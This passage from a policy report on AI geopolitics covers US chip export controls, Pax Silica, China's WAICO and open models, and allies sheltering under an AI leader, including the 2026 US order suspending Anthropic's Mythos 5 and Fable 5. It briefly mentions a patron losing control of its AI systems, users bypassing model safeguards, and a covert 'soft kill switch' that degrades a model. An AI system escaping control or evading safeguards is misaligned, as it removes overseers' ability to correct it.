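The new rule also covers what happens to chips after delivery. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. The article also reports that Commerce may impose import restrictions on a country whose government tolerates evasion. American officials had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government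 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign company can now need a new American authorisation if it takes on a different customer, even for chips it installed years ago. Keeping chips at home is still safer than renting a model, but the owner's rights are narrower than in 2025.

### Export packages and "national champions"

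Alongside these controls, the Trump administration promotes AI exports. The American AI Exports Program, which the president ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a "full stack", which Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) lists as chips and servers, data pipelines, models, security software and cloud services. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department approved 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. By then the programme was called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has called AI "super intelligence" since September.

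Most of the support goes to the sellers, who get faster decisions on export licences, help from American diplomats and priority for federal financing. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) described this financing, at the planning stage, as loans and government investment. The Wall Street Journal reported shortly before the announcement that the government would name more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions" with much the same benefits. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, which relays that report, the purpose is to persuade foreign buyers to choose American technology over Chinese. Buyers still have to pay, though American credit may let them spread the cost, and none of the announced benefits gives poor countries free computing power.

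Approval also gives a consortium access to government support but no export contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their worry seems reasonable for companies like Microsoft, which already sells all over the world. A second route, open since 30 November, covers groups that form around a specific foreign deal. It could bring in buyers that the large companies would have ignored. Its value will depend on whether any of those buyers would otherwise have bought Chinese systems or nothing.

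### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and energy. India became its tenth signatory on 20 February 2026, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The first nine signatories were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Kazakhstan joined in June.

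Those ten, without Kazakhstan, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign it either, although ASML and TSMC make them the two most important links in the supply chain.

Under the State Department's text of the declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), signatories take on more than they receive. They agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce each other's controls. They also plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI security, with five proposed so far. The declaration commits no money and does not guarantee anyone chips or models. It mentions access only in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". But it does not oblige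 anyone to remove Chinese equipment or leave a Chinese-led organisation. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, so the groups' practical value is still unknown.

Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Commerce Department released its new chip rule on the day the pact was signed. The rule restricts three of the nine partners. Singapore and the Emirates face the new licence requirement, and Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers from many allied countries. Signing the pact did not exempt members from the rule, though Washington may still treat their licence applications more favourably.

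### China's offer of training, votes and free models

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and it opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. These principles require little of China and appeal to governments that American export controls exclude. In 2024 China proposed a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. China also promised, in an action plan that year, to hold ten training and seminar programmes by the end of 2025.

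In July 2026 Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That is fewer than 40 places per country if they are divided evenly among the 130 or so countries of the Global South. Courses can help a ministry choose and run AI systems, but they do not supply the chips those systems need.

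Xi made the offer at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it an answer to the Global South. Brazil was also a founder, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By 12 August the number of countries had risen to 38, none of them from the G7 or the European Union.

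Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the organisation's rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote, and the council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders ratify, any 13 of them could block a decision. China has less formal power in the organisation than the United States has over its own export licences, but it could gain a great deal of informal power because the agreement neither limits how much of the budget one donor may provide nor creates a permanent body of independent scientists. The organisation plans to coordinate technical standards, train specialists and match countries that need AI with suppliers, for civilian use only.

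As of late 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organization barely exists in practice. China was the first founder to approve the agreement establishing it, in early November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement took effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

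Chinese companies supply the more tangible things, such as data centres and cloud services. Huawei provides both in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, sometimes with Chinese state loans. In 2021, Senegal opened a government data centre that relied on Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan of roughly $80 million. AI chips are harder for China to export because Huawei makes so few of them.

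Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish open models that anyone can download free of charge, so users pay only for hardware, electricity and staff. For a country with some chips and engineers, this is probably the most valuable form of Chinese aid, though the developers also publish for commercial reasons. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a 2025 version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can keep using that version, but it would slowly fall behind if Alibaba stopped publishing new models.

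Chinese developers would have more reason to stop publishing their models' weights if China took the lead. Publishing weights helps a developer that trails its rivals and lacks the chips to serve customers abroad, but a dominant China would be giving away its main advantage. If developers stopped, a government that relied on free Chinese models would face much the same choice as a customer of American ones.

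### The terms side by side

| Offer | What the recipient gets | Who pays | What it gives up | How supply can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American chips | Chips and servers, often in American-owned data centres | The buyer or the data-centre company | Freedom to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms | Washington refuses a licence, or demands a new one when the use changes |
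| American export packages | Chips, models, security and applications in one bundle | The buyer, perhaps with American federal credit | Whatever the contract requires | Washington refuses a licence, or the company ends the service |
| Pax Silica | A place in the working groups | No funding in the San Francisco text | Some freedom to set its own export controls | Other members exclude it |
| Chinese infrastructure | Data centres, cloud services and a few AI chips | The buyer, sometimes with a Chinese state loan | Debt, and possibly American goodwill | The supplier withholds parts, updates or credit |
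| Chinese open models | Weights to keep and adapt | The developer pays for training, the user for running costs | Nothing formal | Developers stop publishing new versions |
| WAICO and Chinese training | Courses, joint projects and a vote | Members' dues, voluntary donors and China | Nothing formal, though Washington may object | Donors stop paying |

China's formal terms are looser than those of the United States, mainly because it supplies less that it could withhold. Where China controls a scarce input, it uses export licences much as the United States does. In 2025 it required them for several rare earths, and manufacturers in Europe and Japan soon ran short of magnets.

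### What had arrived by the end of 2026

Few of the announcements have yet produced working computers. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). This number is a ceiling on future licences, and 200,000 of the chips are for data centres that American companies will operate. The remaining 100,000, for Qatar's national AI company, are twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country without an agreement.

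Private companies have made most of the actual deliveries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it already had in the Emirates the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100. The Biden administration licensed those shipments, well before the exports programme or Pax Silica existed.

China's record is just as uneven. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later without explanation. The US Commerce Department had warned a week earlier that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips could break American law, so American pressure is a plausible but unproven reason for the withdrawal. Chinese open models, by contrast, can be downloaded by anyone, and so far they have spread further than any Chinese AI hardware programme.

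### Which side people say they would choose

In its annual survey, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asian officials, academics, business people and others whether ASEAN, the region's association, should side with the United States or China if it had to choose. In 2023, 61 per cent chose the United States. China led for the first time in 2024, with 50.5 per cent, and the United States led again in 2025, with 52.3 per cent.

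Answers varied widely between the countries in these averages. In 2024 about three quarters of respondents in Malaysia and Indonesia chose China, while about four fifths in Vietnam and the Philippines chose the United States. Vietnam and the Philippines both have maritime disputes with China, so Walt's theory would predict their answers. The war in Gaza probably explains part of the shift in Malaysia and Indonesia, where many people blamed Washington for supporting Israel. AI had little to do with either result. The 2025 survey closed before the United States announced sweeping tariffs that April, so its figures may be out of date.

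When the 2024 survey asked how ASEAN should deal with the rivalry between the United States and China, only about 8 per cent of respondents said it had to pick a side. The most popular answer was that ASEAN should become more united and resilient to withstand pressure from both countries.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. This trust may help the EU's rules spread, but the EU has no frontier developer to match the American or Chinese ones, so it does not give other countries a third supplier.

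Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, in June 2026 and became a founder of the Chinese-led WAICO a month later. The WAICO agreement does not forbid belonging to both. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese-led system could lose their place in the American coalition. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, was still considering its invitation from Shanghai when she wrote. If Washington sends the warning and carries it out, it will weaken one of the conditions for hedging that Kuik identified, the absence of all-out rivalry, well before any state dominates AI.

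### Technological swing states

Some middle powers are well placed to benefit from being courted by the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states, after the American states that decide close presidential elections. They control important points in supply chains, can develop core technologies and have the strategic flexibility to follow their own agendas. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India.

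Singapore's conduct illustrates all three strategies that Tran describes. It delays and hedges by leaving the invitation to WAICO open, and it aligns selectively by signing the San Francisco Declaration while building on a Chinese model. The third strategy, "normative intermediation", means brokering rules that different governments can accept. Singapore has done this by mapping its AI testing framework onto the American government's, so that a company can use the same tests to show that it follows both.

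Tran argues that brokering matters because nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular answer, and developers have commercial reasons to keep its design secret. Regulators therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. A country whose audits others trust can influence which models they accept, even if it builds none of the best ones. Tran claims only that these practices fit the three countries' position, not that they caused any particular outcome.

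By November 2026 all three countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration. They could still bargain over the terms of their membership, but they would now lose more by switching completely to China than they would have a year earlier. India joined for different reasons than the two smaller countries did.

Much of this leverage, like Egypt's during the Cold War, depends on having two rivals to play off against each other. If one state dominated AI, waiting would no longer bring better offers, and selective alignment would only mean choosing which of the leader's conditions to accept.

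A place in the supply chain would last longer. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities. A dominant United States would still need South Korean memory for years, until its own producer, Micron, could expand enough. A dominant China would probably need it less, just as it would probably have less need for ASML's machines.

Brokering between American and Chinese rules would lose its purpose if only one set of rules mattered. Singapore could still audit the dominant state's models for its neighbours, who would have good reason to want that, but only if that state gave Singapore's auditors access. In 2026 a developer that refuses access risks losing customers to its rival, a risk the dominant state's developers would not face.

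## Sheltering under an AI-leading ally

Many countries that would want protection if one state dominated AI already have a defence treaty with the United States, the more likely leader. Such a country could shelter under its ally's AI instead of building its own frontier models. In both sheltering and bandwagoning, the weaker state sides with the leader, but a sheltering state already relies on the leader as a friend and usually fears another state. Japan would be sheltering if it relied on American models while the United States dominated AI, and bandwagoning if it gave in to a dominant China.

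The Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson argues that small states need shelter before a crisis to reduce the risk, during it to absorb the shock and afterwards to recover. An ally with the best AI could find flaws in a small country's software before attackers did, help block an attack and help repair the damage. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), there is a case for seeking such protection because the next big advance in cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China. But being an ally does not guarantee access to the best systems. In mid-2026 the Trump administration was keeping the most powerful American models from allies. Even after the administration relaxed its controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

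China could offer shelter in this sense to very few countries. North Korea is its only formal defence ally, and North Korea built its own nuclear weapons anyway. If China dominated AI, most countries that relied on its systems would do so out of fear or for gain. The evidence on shelter therefore comes mainly from American alliances.

### Why allies doubt a promise to fight for them

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Extended deterrence applies the same threat to an attack on an ally. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, keeping that promise might have destroyed the United States. As Narang (2014) puts it in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, deterrence depended on whether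 Soviet officials believed that Washington would risk New York to save London or Paris.

A protected state fears that its protector will fail to help when war comes (abandonment) and that the alliance will drag it into a war it wants no part in (entrapment). Protectors fear entrapment too, since an ally that feels safe may provoke its neighbours. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a firm promise may embolden the ally, but a weak one leaves it in doubt and may tempt an enemy to attack.

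Countries that host an ally's AI infrastructure have already experienced some entrapment. During the American war with Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

Protectors make their promises more believable mainly by stationing troops on the ally's territory. Lanoszka argues that allies trust conventional ground forces more than nuclear weapons based on their soil. Troops can help win a battle, and an attack on them would make it hard for the protector to stay out. Joint military planning also lets the protector restrain its ally, which reduces the risk of entrapment. On this account, a large troop withdrawal without the ally's agreement does far more damage than an unfriendly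 speech.

The terms of a treaty may also matter. Narang examined defence pacts from 1950 to 2001 and found that allies spent less on defence, and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, when the pact specified precisely when it applied and set up joint military institutions. But protectors probably write their most detailed treaties with the countries they care about most, so the terms may partly reflect an existing commitment.

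### Whether protection keeps allies from arming

An ally that trusts its protector has less reason to build nuclear weapons, so scholars use nuclear programmes to measure how well security guarantees work. Early statistical studies had mixed results. In two that Narang reviews, a pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to acquire nuclear weapons but had no clear effect on whether it tried to. Other studies found that states with guarantees were more likely to start a nuclear programme.

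Bleek and Lorber (2013) found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* that states with a security guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. They compared many countries statistically and studied South Korea in detail from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They also used better data on guarantees and traced why earlier studies had reached conflicting results. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) describe the finding as robust in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, their introduction to the journal issue containing the article.

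Even under American protection, 12 of 27 states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to a count that Miller (2016) cites in *Article Review 50*. The count does not refute Bleek and Lorber, because a state with a dangerous neighbour is more likely both to receive a guarantee and to want nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka counts five of fourteen NATO allies that at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only one of seven Warsaw Pact members. The Soviet Union had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so its allies probably held back more from fear of it than from trust in its protection. For the same reason, if China dominated AI and its partners built no frontier AI, that would not show that they felt safe.

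Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that weak states want nuclear weapons only when they lack a fully reliable security guarantee. Miller points out that West Germany is a difficult case for this argument. It had a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers on its territory and physical access to American nuclear weapons, and it still wanted its own.

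Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that the United States needed threats as well as protection to stop it. A vulnerable state can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it wants its own weapons as insurance. The United States therefore threatened to withdraw its protection if West Germany continued and promised to maintain it if West Germany stopped. West Germany gave in because it depended so heavily on American forces.

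Miller finds the history convincing but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. President Lyndon Johnson's administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would have shared. West Germany then showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons, even though American troops were still stationed there.

Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if fear of abandonment drives an ally towards the bomb, a threat to abandon it should make matters worse. He expects economic and technological pressure to work better if the ally depends on the protector's goods. Some evidence suggests that conditional threats do limited harm. In late 2023 and early 2024, researchers asked 110 officials and experts from sixteen European NATO members how strongly they would support a national bomb, on a scale from one to five. Average support was 1.9. It rose to 2.18 if Washington threatened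 to abandon the country unless it spent more on defence, and to 2.35 if Washington withdrew its protection or its troops without conditions.

An AI leader would have the kind of leverage Lanoszka considers most effective, because its allies would use its technology every day. It could demand that an ally close a frontier AI project or stop selling chip-making equipment to the rival, and threaten to restrict access to its technology if the ally refused. A sheltered government should expect such demands even from a protector that intends to keep its promises.

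### South Korea and the Washington Declaration

In 1971 the Nixon administration withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers. President Park Chung-hee soon started a secret nuclear weapons programme and tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American pressure stopped the purchase in 1976. Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, became president in 1977.

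Lanoszka recounts that in mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Many South Koreans evidently thought neither was worth much if American soldiers left. Carter eventually gave up his plan to withdraw them and South Korea built no bomb, but it went on violating nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s.

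The doubts returned after North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested publicly that South Korea might have to build a bomb. That April he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created a Nuclear Consultative Group for joint planning. The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula, though the American president kept sole authority over any launch. In return, South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. An American submarine able to carry nuclear missiles visited Busan in July. Polls have continued to show that around 70 per cent or more of South Koreans want a national bomb, so the declaration seems to have reassured the government more than the public.

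Allies could ask for a similar group on AI, with a right to be told before the leader restricted a model. Even that would be an improvement for many of them. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reports that, before the July 2026 summit, European allies were frustrated that Washington had swung between export controls and wider access to the models most capable in cyber operations. It adds that the official programme hardly touched on the issue.

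### How Britain lost access to American atomic research

Britain's experience during the Second World War shows that a country can keep a powerful ally and still lose access to the ally's technology. British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible and passed their findings to the United States. The American project soon overtook theirs, and early in 1943 American officials sharply reduced what they shared.

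Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored cooperation that August in the Quebec Agreement. They pledged that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat.

Both arrangements were secret, and within a year of the second one Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement. They wanted to protect a national secret and had no particular quarrel with Britain.

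Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. A year later Britain gave up its veto over American use of nuclear weapons in return for a little technical information. A British team led by a veteran of the Manhattan Project tested the country's first bomb off Western Australia in October 1952, and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed fuller exchanges with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. Only Britain met that condition, and it signed a Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States in July.

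Britain therefore regained access partly by showing that it could manage without it. This is one argument for an ally to keep the ability to build frontier AI. But Britain's independence did not last. Lanoszka notes that of the two European allies that built nuclear weapons, only France can maintain its arsenal without American technical support.

An ally excluded from frontier AI would have less time to build its own than Britain had to build a bomb. The bomb Britain tested in 1952 could destroy a city even though American designs were better, but a frontier model that took six years to reproduce would be far out of date. The ally would also need agreements that outlast the leaders who make them, preferably approved in public by the protector's legislature.

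### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues examine the most extreme form of shelter in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that the superpowers race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage. Middle powers cannot win this race, and those that supply key parts could probably delay it only for a handful of years. A middle power might therefore ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the "Vassal's Wager". It pays off only if four things happen:

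1. The patron gains overwhelming AI capabilities before its rival does.
2. It keeps control of its own AI systems.
3. It avoids a ruinous war with the rival, which may attack when it realises that it is about to lose.
4. It then respects its ally's sovereignty, although the ally can no longer do anything about it if it does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a 70 per cent chance of then keeping control, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a ruinous war and a 70 per cent chance of treating its ally well. Each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the chance that all four do is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to every figure raises this only to about 40 per cent.

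Allying with the patron may be a poor bet and still be better than the alternatives. A war between the superpowers or a loss of control over AI could ruin a neutral country too, so neither danger is a reason to stay neutral unless neutrality makes it less likely. On the figures above, the chance of escaping both is 56 per cent. If a victorious rival had a 10 per cent chance of treating the patron's ally well, the ally's overall chance of a good outcome would be 0.56 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 26 per cent. If either winner had a 40 per cent chance of treating a neutral country well, the neutral country's chance would be 0.56 × 0.4, or about 22 per cent.

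Siding with the patron is narrowly the better choice here, but it would be the worse one if that 40 per cent were above 46. The choice depends on how much better the winner would treat its friends than countries that had stayed out of the contest, and on how harshly the rival would treat the patron's friends. Nobody can estimate either with much confidence. China's neighbours have the strongest reason to side with the United States, because they have the most to fear from a Chinese victory. If governments could agree to stop the race, as Amadori and colleagues would prefer, they could improve the 56 per cent, which would help every country.

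Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also thinks that middle powers would find it very hard to catch up with the United States, but it wants them to bargain before they commit to relying on it. It argues that they should help the United States against China and insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, Forethought thinks they should be willing to turn to China. They could also host data centres for the AI companies, buy shares in those companies, and use so much AI that cutting off their access would be expensive.

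Such access might be enough to keep an ally prosperous. Forethought points out that AI needs factories, expertise and established customers to create value, and that most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those assets. A dominant government could undo this by limiting competition or charging foreigners more. An ally's threat to turn to China would also lose its force under American dominance, and Japan would struggle to make such a threat credible at all. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* likewise urges middle powers to import frontier systems.

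Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for governments that choose alignment. They should set out in writing what access they are entitled to and when the ally may suspend it, and employ enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and preserve the option to leave. Such an agreement would protect them against confusion or a sudden change of policy, but not against an ally determined to break it.

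### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear guarantee works best as a deterrent, so a protector can promise the same weapons to thirty allies while expecting to use them for none. Under AI shelter, an ally's hospitals, banks and armies would use the protector's service every day, on chips that the protector could have used at home. The ally could therefore lose some or all of its access without any crisis or broken treaty, simply because chips were scarce and the protector served domestic customers first.

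Access can also stop without warning, as in Brookings's account of the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Gupta worries more about a "soft kill switch", in which the provider slows a model's responses, lowers its accuracy or supplies an older version, and denies having done anything. She argues that a delay of 200 milliseconds in a targeting system could turn a precise strike into a catastrophe. A slight decline in a model is harder to notice than the departure of a division of soldiers, and an ally may miss it unless it regularly tests its model against the one that the protector's own forces use.

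Foreign data centres are a poor substitute for foreign troops. American soldiers in South Korea would be in danger if war came, and removing them takes months. But an American company can stop serving a country from a data centre inside its borders without removing any chips, so the data centre reassures the host only if the host also has the model's weights and staff who can run them.

While an ally cannot test a promise of nuclear protection without a war, it can learn how reliable an AI supplier is from years of daily use. AI companies also have a financial reason to keep serving foreign customers. But that record of service comes from a period when customers could still switch suppliers, so it may not predict how a supplier would behave once they couldn't.

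The nuclear comparison is weakest when the protector becomes the danger. American nuclear weapons protected West Germany from the Soviet Union, and nobody expected them to protect it from the United States. Under AI dominance, the rival has already fallen behind, and an ally may worry most about what its protector will demand next. No quantity of American troops or models would reduce that danger unless the United States had already accepted binding limits on its own conduct.

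The years after 1991 offer some reassurance. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States kept its alliances in Europe and Asia, and NATO later took in new members. The United States did not treat its allies as subjects, even though they had nowhere else to go. But it still wanted their bases, markets and diplomatic support, and some of them could have built nuclear weapons if it had treated them badly. An AI leader that still needed such things from its allies might behave the same way. One with a decisive strategic advantage would need them far less, and its allies would have to rely on its habits and goodwill.

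## When access was cut off: the American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to foreign nationals. The public model was back within three weeks. Even so, the episode is the closest thing to an experiment on how allies react when a leading state withdraws access to AI, because governments that had been counting on those models lost them overnight and much of their response is on record.

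### From restricted release to worldwide shutdown

Anthropic kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was so good at finding exploitable flaws in software. From early April, about 50 organisations used it to check their own code under a programme called Project Glasswing, and on 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In April it planned to give British banks access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions had access by 5 June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The EU negotiated access to the next version, Mythos 5, for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's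 *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Allied governments were therefore already getting the most capable model case by case from a private company before Washington stepped in.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to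 comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to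 vetted partners.

The order showed that foreign customers can lose access to the models without having broken any rule. A single letter to one company cut them off, including some banks and public bodies in allied countries. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security firm Indusface, told Business Standard that the order had broken the assumption that the best technology stays available to anyone who licenses it (*Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*).

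### What people said in June

Most of the politicians who spoke up called for sovereign AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can cut others off from it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, described the order as a wake-up call. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, an idea similar to later proposals for a jointly funded frontier model. Nolan (2026) quotes all three in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. None of the three controlled a national budget, so they could demand investment without having to fund it.

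British reactions were more mixed. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain's own regulators for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain's AI capability was the central question for national security. Canadian leaders also voiced alarm, according to *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026).

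The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Japan's Finance Ministry formally asked Washington to explain the order, according to an unconfirmed report on the website Tech Jacks Solutions. In July the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) advised Tokyo to take part in drafting American safety standards while finding more suppliers and securing AI infrastructure at home. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

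*Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in the Dong-Ilbo, a leading South Korean newspaper, compared the order with 2019, when Washington restricted exports to Huawei and expected companies in allied countries to comply. This time, South Korea itself could face the restrictions. The column recommended domestic models for defence and government, systems that can switch between suppliers from different countries, and a place in the supply chain as hard to replace as ASML's.

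*Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that India is Anthropic's second-largest market and had only just gained access to Mythos when the order came. The debate there produced proposals for a $5 billion fund and calls to adopt open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. In the Philippines, the columnist Carljoe Javier also raised the issue of sovereignty in *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty* (2026). These are mostly the views of businesses and commentators, so they are little evidence of what either government intended. A government's silence would not show that it accepted the order either, because a country that made little use of frontier models had little reason to complain.

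None of the politicians Nolan quotes suggested turning to China. But the German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and that American export controls cannot restrict them. A company or ministry can download an open Chinese model without signing anything or telling anyone, so a shift towards China could be well under way before official statements mention it.

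### Building models or bargaining for access

European researchers saw the order as a warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. European countries had built up Airbus together to compete with American aircraft makers.

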